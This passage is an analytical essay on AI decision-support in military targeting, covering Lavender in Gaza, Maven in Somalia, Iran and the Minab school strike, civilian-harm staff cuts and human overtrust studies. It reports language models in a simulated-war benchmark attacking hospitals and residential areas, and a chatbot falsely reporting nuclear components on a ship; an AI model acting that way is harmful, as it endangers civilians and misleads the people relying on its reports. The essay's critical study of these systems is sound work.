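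If the software had only supplied more targets of the usual kind, the number of devastated families should have risen roughly in line with the number of strikes. Most of the increase came from greater harm per target. The higher limit, the loss of warnings and the use of 1,000- and 2,000-pound bombs probably explain much of it, but software that looked for people at home might too. The comparison is crude because families had crowded together after fleeing, and some died in ground fighting or from artillery.

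The dates also suggest that policy came first. The limit of 20 applied from the first day, but Abraham's sources say the military approved automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks later. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

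Half the targets in the first five days were what the military calls "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that the real purpose of such strikes was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. If so, the damage to civilian life was part of the goal and not a side effect, and a procedure for limiting side effects would have done little to reduce it. The air force's chief of staff said that all these attacks had a legitimate military target.

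Analysts disagree about how much each factor contributed to the death toll. An essay in Just Security listed several possible explanations, including Hamas's use of human shields and tunnels, looser Israeli targeting rules and bombs with a larger blast. Some critics have called Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine". But according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they argue that the machine's efficiency enables a state policy, so even they don't treat the software as the sole cause.

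*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, and adds that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems.

B. himself partly defended the software. Everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Officers picking names by hand while grieving might have made more mistakes per name, but they could not have picked nearly as many names.

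The sources also disagree about when the mass bombing of junior militants took place, which greatly affects how much of the harm can be attributed to Lavender. An officer called E. told Abraham it lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If he is right, most of it happened before the military approved automatic use of the lists. Another source said everyone Lavender marked, tens of thousands of people, became a target a few weeks into the war, once Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. In that case, Lavender may have contributed to a large share of the deaths.

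The rules and the software also depended on each other. The new rules allowed strikes on tens of thousands of junior fighters while they were with their families, and the software made it practical to look for them all. With the same software but a limit of five, officers would have had to drop many of the strikes on family homes, as B. found, although the phone model would still have allowed strikes on some crowded houses. With a limit of 20 but only the old target bank, they would probably have run short of names within weeks, as they had in earlier wars.

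## What do United States operations show?

American forces have used targeting software since at least 2017, in several countries and under different rules. This variation should make it easier than in Gaza to separate the software's effect from the policy's, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and its own staff may not be able to find out. Most of the evidence is totals from before and after a change, plus a few strikes that journalists have reconstructed.

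### What Maven does

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trains algorithms to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in images and video, a technique called computer vision. The Maven Smart System is software from the data company Palantir that brings those detections together with other intelligence on one screen. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, describes much of how they work:

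1. Algorithms search footage from drones, satellites and other sensors for objects of interest.
2. The system combines what they detect with radar, text and other data, tracks possible targets and analyses people's routines.
3. It helps staff choose among targets and weapons. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it for both in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.
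4. Staff plan the strike in the same program by clicking, dragging and dropping, which Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

So Maven can help produce most of a candidate, including the weapon, before anyone estimates collateral damage.

Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, counting the targets it dismissed. He also said that a team of 20 using Maven had outperformed the cell of about 2,000 people behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both claims appear in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If those 20 people had to review 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

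Whitworth was describing his own agency's programme, and his figures measure output, not how many targets staff had identified correctly. The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 per cent. Newer models are presumably better, but Airwars says accuracy can still fall below 30 per cent in deserts, and that snow, thick foliage and decoys also cause trouble.

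We can't learn much about the danger to civilians from a single accuracy figure, because it combines two kinds of error. If the software misses a rocket launcher, the attacker loses a target, but if it labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher, somebody may bomb the lorry.

### Somalia before and after

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that housed American special forces. By then, the United States had been fighting al-Shabaab and other armed groups there for over a decade. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the joint investigation, gives the counts from which the deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated.

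| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Share of strikes reported to have hurt civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher rate of deaths per strike. In Gaza, by contrast, most of the increase between the 2014 and 2023 wars came from greater harm per target.

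The last row helps explain the higher rate. Strikes that hurt civilians seem to have become more common, with about 9 in the first period and at least 31 in the second. They did not become deadlier, killing between two and three people each on average in both periods.

The share of harmful strikes rose by about 6 percentage points, but this rise is uncertain because two samples this small would typically differ by about 5 points by chance. The number of strikes rose by far too much for chance to explain.

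We still can't tell from this what the software did, because the rules changed in the same year. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened both requirements. It also let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

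Looser rules alone would likely produce more strikes and more harm per strike, and so would software that found targets faster but made more mistakes. The same totals are also compatible with software that made each strike somewhat safer, if the new rules did enough damage to hide the improvement. The Intercept's version of the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, but the headline also suggests that AI caused the rise in deaths, which these figures can't establish.

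To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon has not published a list showing which strikes used Maven. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, so careful records may not have been a priority.

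The military's own count was far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, maintained in February 2020 that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. By that count, no civilians died before Maven and two died afterwards, which is too few to compare. RAND found that aerial video usually misses people inside buildings, which is a reason to doubt such a low figure, although Airwars' count also depends on local reports that may contain mistakes. Palantir told the investigators in 2026 that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Their article included no reply from the Pentagon.

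Repeating the comparison with recent official data would be even harder, because in 2025 Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for its strikes. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Their surveillance focused mostly on the compound. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle.

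According to Shabibi, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres from the raid. Two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, a father of five called Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

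As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But detecting a vehicle does not establish who is inside or where they are going, and those were the facts that mattered. A commander in the middle of a raid had good reason to fear that the vehicle was carrying fighters, and probably had little time to find out.

If Maven had not been running, perhaps nobody would have noticed the vehicle, and the men would have got home. On another night the same detection might have saved the soldiers from an ambush. In either case, the software flagged a candidate target that people would not have proposed, and the commander had to judge it with the information available in those few minutes.

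### A death that may or may not involve AI

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, the American military had never before said this publicly about individual strikes.

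One of the bombs hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally, and in January 2025 sent his family a letter of condolence. If software did help select that car, he would be the first civilian any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

When Airwars and The Independent, a British newspaper, asked Central Command about the strike, a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

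Both statements could be true if nobody records which targets the software proposed. In that case the first is nearly worthless, because an investigation will find no indication of AI if the files have no place to mention it. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says that none has so far examined the technology used to choose the target.

The gap looks avoidable. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products generated with it. If strike files included that disclosure, investigators could compare strikes with and without it.

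### Thousands of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began their air war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about twice Israel's daily rate in the first five days of the Gaza war. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, puts the total at 13,500 American strikes and reports that the Maven Smart System supported almost all of them. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding.

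"Supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to recommending the target, and accounts differ on how much the AI did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both may describe the same work, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it.

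If Maven really supported nearly every strike, there is no useful comparison group of strikes made without it. Researchers could compare the Iran war with earlier American campaigns, but those had different enemies, rules and weapons.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session. The missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. After the first missile struck, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room, according to an analysis in Just Security.

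Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review gave Bloomberg the fullest account of what went wrong. They cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in Maven (relayed in Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed it as part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. A fence separated the school from the base by 2016, so the database entry was well over ten years old, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football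 pitch and playground markings. It also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

One analyst did notice changes at the site and logged remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the remarks. Officers at Central Command reportedly created the targeting coordinates from the old entry without checking it against current images.

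The 2015 instruction normally required satellite images to be no more than 90 days old. If that limit still applied in 2026, it might have helped, but a recent image might not have been enough. Semafor notes that reviewers who believed the site was military would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new photographs with old ones.

A casualty estimate could have come out low even if the analyst did everything correctly, because a target labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility would normally add no civilians to the count. The population tables have figures for schools, but the analyst would have had no reason to look them up.

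### Did AI have a part in it?

In early reporting on the error, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it probably reflected a common human mistake. Semafor's sources also blamed people.

In the September account, the software played a larger part. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes, when it had once taken hours. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although the officials could not explain why they thought it would.

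Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or any gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. This means some staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The false label was much older than Maven, and nobody has reported that an algorithm mistook the school for a base. But the software reportedly ranked the mislabelled site highly and sped up the process, and its presence seems to have made some people less careful. On the evidence so far, AI had a role, though the error began with people and old records.

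Torpey also describes a special operations analyst who used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. This error originated in the software, unlike the one at Minab, which the software passed along.

Several important things about Minab remain unknown:

- whether planners would have chosen the site for the first day without Maven's recommendation
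- whether anyone estimated the collateral damage, and what the estimate was
- whether any person looked at a recent image of the building before the launch
- how many other entries in the database were equally out of date

There is limited evidence on the last of these. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

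Outdated entries matter more as a campaign gets faster. If 1 in 200 were outdated, a force striking 10 targets a day would hit a wrong target about every three weeks and might learn from it. A force striking 1,000 a day would hit about five on the first day.

The Pentagon opened an investigation into the incident in March and says it is still under way. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described it as unpublished on 23 October. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly.

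President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". The department declined to comment on the report, though a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians".

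### Fewer people to look for civilians

No one from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. According to Torpey, these teams had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent across the department, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

A person assigned to look for civilians might have found the school's website in minutes. But if such a search took 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about three working days for ten people and six weeks for one. At that rate, the old team could have checked the first day's list if planners had shared it a week in advance.

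The staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023, fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Two defence officials confirmed that the number was still nine in July 2026. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records. Officials said that its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

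Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the department pushed him out, told The Intercept that the centre survives mainly so that officials can say they are following the law. He has a grievance, but the staffing figures come from the Pentagon. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, made the milder point that the centre had very little time to show its value. It trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies before the cuts, but nobody has measured whether that training prevented any deaths.

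According to the same report, the centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. This could help, because RAND found the military's casualty data scattered across spreadsheets, and software is good at searching scattered files. But the main difficulty has always been that the files lack evidence from the ground. If the video never showed the people in the building, an assistant that reads the military's own video summaries faster will reach the same wrong answer sooner. Scrapping the records database presumably leaves the assistant with fewer records to work from.

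### What the military accepted in Yemen

In 2025 the United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes in seven weeks against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress accepts three of those incidents, as Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) explains:

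| Place | Civilian deaths the Pentagon accepts |
|---|---|
| A home in Sanaa, 6 April | 5 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 |
| A detention centre | 68 |

This is a significant admission, because the port strikes killed more civilians than any American attack the military had acknowledged since the 2017 bombing in West Mosul, and few other countries publish such reports. The official counts are also close to the independent counts from Airwars, which had found three or four deaths at the home in Sanaa and at least 84 at the port.

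The total is still only 153, about two thirds of Airwars' minimum. Since the Pentagon and Airwars roughly agree about those two incidents, most of the gap probably comes from the 27 or more incidents that the Pentagon did not accept. Airwars had referred all three accepted cases to the military. This suggests that official counts depend heavily on outsiders, although the military might have found these cases without the referrals.

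Emily Tripp, who runs Airwars, called the port attack a "monumental mistake". It may have been one. But most of the dead worked at the port, which would have counted as dual-use under the 2015 method, so a proper estimate could have been very high. A commander could have approved the strikes anyway, which would be at least as troubling as a mistake.

The strikes also injured 171 people, bringing the total to 251 casualties as American estimates count them. That is more than eight times the limit of 30 that applied in Iraq in 2003. Without the original estimate, nobody outside the military can tell whether planners failed to foresee those casualties or foresaw them and judged them acceptable. Better intelligence would help only in the first case. Airwars does not connect the Yemen strikes with AI, so they are evidence about how strikes are reviewed, not about the software.

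### What later estimates lose

Casualty estimates can improve only if someone finds out what happened after earlier strikes. Such follow-up was already rare before 2025, and the cuts came as the military relied more heavily on Maven. The timing is unfortunate because past experience is least useful just after the method of finding targets changes.

Suppose new software doubles the share of strikes that hit a misidentified target, from 2 in 100 to 4 in 100. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, investigators would have to review about 1,100 randomly chosen strikes from before the software was introduced and another 1,100 from after. If each review took one person a week, Central Command's old team of ten would need about four and a half years, and its one remaining member would need about 45. Showing that software had halved the rate from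 4 in 100 to 2 would take just as many reviews, so the cuts also make it harder for Maven's supporters to prove their case.

The sample has to be random, so it can't be drawn from the military's existing files, most of which begin with a report of harm. The war with Iran has produced enough strikes to sample.

The software also keeps changing. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to remove safeguards against the use of Claude for surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By October, Palantir's chief technology officer said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That may be true of speed and reliability, but a new model may tend to select different targets and make different mistakes, so an estimate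 corrected for the old model's errors could be wrong for the new one. Checking this would require new on-the-ground reviews of strikes, by teams that now have fewer than 20 people in total.

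## Can human reviewers or better software make up for it?

Decision-support systems leave the final decision to a person, so a careful reviewer could in principle correct the software's poor choices of targets. How often reviewers can do this depends on how well people judge targets without the software and how they respond to its recommendations.

### Experts agree on the principle but not on the numbers

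In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who work on law, morality and war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

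The academics and officers, unlike the ordinary citizens, responded well to the facts that should matter. They also understood the principle in the abstract, but neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on how many casualties would be too many. Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes what is missing as a coefficient, the number you would multiply a target's military value by to get the permitted number of civilian casualties. He says that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

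In the survey, Americans and non-Americans differed considerably, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Three years after the study appeared, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers risk killing 20 civilians in a strike on a junior fighter. Survey answers given in peacetime seem to be weak evidence of what an army will do once its leaders change the rules.

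The law allows reasonable commanders to differ, so disagreement doesn't prove that anybody is applying it wrongly. But such disagreement makes the protection of civilians depend on who is on duty. Suppose three officers would accept at most 5, 10 and 20 casualties for the same target, and the estimate is 12. A strike sent to one of them at random has a one in three chance of approval. If planners can resubmit it after a refusal, again at random, the chance of approval within three attempts is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. Software trained on approved strikes would also learn mostly from the most permissive officer's decisions.

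Politics may explain some of the disagreement. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* reports an experiment that asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgements responded to relevant facts but also correlated with their ideology, although the correlation can't show that ideology caused the difference. More reassuringly, van Aaken reports in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* that the wording of a case had little effect on judges who applied a similar test in constitutional law. But judges who aren't swayed by wording can still disagree with each other.

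*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the 2020 study, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute suggests focusing on what a military does before it decides to attack and how it investigates harm afterwards. This is sensible, but the Israeli and American militaries cut back on those steps as their strikes became more frequent.

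The disagreement matters much less when officers compare two ways of hitting the same target. They need something like Sulitzeanu-Kenan's coefficient to decide whether killing a fighter is worth 12 civilian casualties, but not to see that 1 casualty is better than 12 if both strikes would kill the same fighter with the same resources. If the safer strike takes six more hours of surveillance, someone has to decide what those hours are worth, but that is easier than deciding what the fighter is worth.

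### What people do with a machine's advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and Clingo gave people simulated control of an armed drone. The two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald. Each participant made a first choice, heard a robot's opinion and then made a final choice. According to UC Merced, Holbrook's university, the researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random.

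UC Merced's *Study* reports that participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, and their final choices about 50 per cent. In 100 decisions, then, about 70 would be right at first, and the robot's random advice would contradict about 35 of those. For only 50 to be right at the end, participants must have deferred to the robot on at least 20 of the 35, and on more if it also led them to correct some mistakes.

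The participants seem to have taken the task seriously. Before it began, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. Interviews afterwards suggested that they had.

Military cadets did better in a newer experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of each aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

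In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, the researchers estimate that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of the cases in which the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, experience with AI and skill at the task. Skill matters because the public scored only 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Military training may explain the remaining difference, but the study can't isolate its effect, and the public took the test three years before the cadets.

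The cadets trusted advice more when the researchers described its source as extensively tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of those cases, compared with 4.6 per cent when the source was described as still being tested. It is sensible to trust a well-tested source more, but the label was worthless in this experiment because both sources were equally likely to be wrong. An officer who relies on a system's test results can be misled in the same way if the military has changed the system's settings since the test.

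The rate at which cadets rejected correct AI advice is probably far lower than Kahn and colleagues report. Their figure of 44.4 per cent would suggest that distrust is the bigger problem. But it comes from 516 trials, about the number one would expect if it covered every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. If cadets' first answers were right about as often as in practice, 77 per cent of the time, roughly 200 of the 229 reported rejections were cases where they had nothing to change.

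Neither experiment closely resembles a targeting cell. Participants worked alone, identified one object at a time and had no casualty estimate, legal adviser or quota. Holbrook's task may be closer in one respect, because its participants could not easily check the advice, just as a reviewer often can't see who is inside a house. Real systems should be right much more often than a robot that gives random advice. That helps, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people catch fewer errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

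The cadet study also could not measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated records before the strike on the school in Minab. A reviewer who never thinks of a safer strike because the software didn't suggest one makes the same sort of error.

Better training would not help much if orders tell people to defer to the software. Abraham's sources described something like this with Lavender, saying that one officer spent about 20 seconds reviewing each name it produced. Kahn and colleagues think that reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. On either account, the most important decision came before anyone reviewed individual names.

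### Precautions in the settings

If the duty to verify targets applies at every stage, as Wolf argues, it covers the people who choose a system's settings. Wolf divides the work into several decisions:

- which groups of people the military may lawfully attack
- whether people, software or both will look for their members
- which features the software will look for
- how closely a person must match those features
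- how staff will identify and locate the person before the strike.

In one of his examples, a person who shows every feature on the list has a 99 per cent chance of being a fighter, but only half of all fighters show every feature. If there are 1,000 fighters, a system that requires every feature flags 500 of them and about 5 civilians. Suppose commanders then accept a looser match, and the system flags 800 fighters and 89 civilians. Civilians are about 10 per cent of everyone flagged, but 22 per cent (84 of 384) of the people whom the looser match added.

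A reviewer who opens one of those 384 files sees a person who meets the standard. Whoever loosened the standard has already decided to put 84 more civilians on the list to find 300 more fighters. Wolf considers a precaution feasible, and so compulsory, when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Commanders would therefore have to compare the two settings before using either.

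The treaty addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who adjusts a setting months earlier arguably does neither. But the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which Wolf cites, held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about potential targets. That duty begins before any particular attack, so it seems reasonable to hold the commander who adopts a setting responsible for it.

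Wolf's argument also shows what a good human check would involve. A reviewer can check whether the result seems right given the data the software used, or can apply a test the software did not. The second is usually more promising. If the system flagged a man because of a phone that now belongs to his brother, a reviewer who rereads the phone records will probably repeat the mistake, while a photograph of the person carrying the phone might reveal it. Both kinds of check take time and will sometimes reject real fighters as targets, and a military may weigh those drawbacks too.

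All this concerns whether the person is a lawful target. Wolf observes that attacking people at home would appear to maximise collateral damage, but treats that choice as falling under the separate duty to take care in choosing the means and methods of attack. A system could verify targets to a very high standard and still propose the most harmful way of killing each fighter it correctly identifies.

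### Should software judge proportionality?

Software could support the proportionality decision by recommending an answer, or by supplying facts such as the number of civilians nearby. The legal objection to letting it recommend an answer is strong. A machine-learning system assesses a strike by how closely it resembles cases in its training data, but proportionality depends on the circumstances of the particular attack and the aims of the war. Proportionality also requires someone to weigh human lives against a military gain, although the two have no common unit. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, which people learn from military experience and training rather than from a formula.

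The survey by Statman and colleagues weakens this objection in one way, because experienced people gave inconsistent answers and software would at least be consistent. But it also shows why nobody could establish that the software was right. Developers would have to train it on examples that people had labelled proportionate or excessive, and officers disagree about the labels. The software's accuracy would therefore measure only how well it imitated the people its developers had chosen. If it were trained on American officers' answers, it could score 95 per cent on a test made from such answers and still be more permissive than most Israeli officers in the survey.

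Even software that only supplies facts can alter the legal judgement, because it can in effect determine who counts as a civilian. Suppose a program classifies every man carrying a gun in a certain district as a fighter, when some are shopkeepers guarding their stock. A commander who relies on it may reason well about proportionality and still count too few civilians.

The population tables in the older procedure also rest on other people's assumptions, but staff can read those assumptions and replace a figure if refugees have moved in. Staff have a much harder time correcting a score that combines hundreds of signals when nobody can say which ones produced it. This is a good reason to prefer tools that show their evidence, but not to reject every tool that counts civilians.

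### The case for automation

There is a strong case for automating tasks that don't involve judging proportionality. Cameras and software could keep watching for civilians after staff had finished an estimate, and update it until the weapon was released. That might have stopped some of the strikes in Gaza that relied on estimates several hours old. Software could also compare alternatives, and handle routine paperwork so that people had more time for difficult cases.

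In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, a paper for the Naval War College, United States Air Force officer Thorne (2020) argues that AI's main contribution is greater foreseeability, which helps professionals follow the rules on distinction and proportionality. Foreseeability matters legally because the proportionality rule concerns the harm that attackers expect. Better forecasts would also leave commanders with fewer excuses, because it is harder to call a family's death unforeseeable if the system had included them in its estimate.

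One could go further and argue that if a tool would reliably save civilians with little loss of military advantage, a military that has it but doesn't use it is failing to take a feasible precaution. Wolf's analysis is compatible with this, since he sees no intrinsic reason for AI to misidentify more people than the methods it replaces.

A rule that people must always be free to overrule the software would not have saved the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and substituted their own mistaken judgement.

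The evidence for a general benefit is much weaker. Maven's speed doesn't show that fewer civilians die, the figures from Somalia can't isolate the software's effect, and CNA's ideas for preventing harm are still proposals. There seems to be no public study that compares casualties, counted on the ground, from strikes with and without software to protect civilians under the same rules.

Whether software gives reviewers more time for hard cases depends on how many cases there are. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, for a total of 4,800 minutes. With 100 candidates a day, they can spend 48 minutes on each. If software identifies 80 easy candidates that need only 6 minutes each, those take 480 minutes, leaving 216 minutes for each of the other 20. But if the software also raises the number of candidates to 1,000, of which 800 are easy, the easy ones take all 4,800 minutes, leaving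 none for the 200 hard ones.

A commander could keep the improvement by refusing to let the target list grow. Whether that happens depends on why the military bought the software, and so far the Pentagon and the Israeli military have mostly advertised its speed.

### Language models that choose targets

General-purpose language models are now part of some planning systems, and researchers can observe what these models choose. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air wars, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each war, six copies of one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30 that included diplomacy, cyber operations, and strikes on military, dual-use and purely civilian targets.

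Drinkall scored the harm of attacking each kind of dual-use or civilian target by averaging the civilian death tolls of three real attacks. A bridge scored 5, a railway station 30, a hospital 210 and a residential area 221.

All three models attacked purely civilian sites in some of their simulations, and the rate ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average harm score of a strike on a dual-use or civilian target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

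Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 actions, so about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA's actions were strikes on civilian sites. An officer who ordered an attack on a hospital or a refugee camp that often, about once in every 70 decisions, would be dangerous. These strikes targeted civilians, so the harm to them was not a side effect.

We can learn less from the benchmark about side effects themselves. It gives no harm score to strikes on military targets, including weapons factories, so bombing the rocket factory at noon would look as harmless as bombing it at two in the morning. The models couldn't choose the hour or the weapon anyway. The main score is the average harm per strike, so a model can improve its score by adding small attacks. Ten strikes on bridges with an average of 5 would score better than a single strike on a railway station at 30, even though they do more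 harm in total (50).

Drinkall presents the scores as relative measures and the exercise as a proof of concept, which seems right. The three models are now well behind the best available, and none had been adapted for military use. Still, the large gap between LLaMA and Gemini suggests that replacing one model with another, as the Pentagon recently did with Claude, could make harmful proposals more or less common under the same rules.

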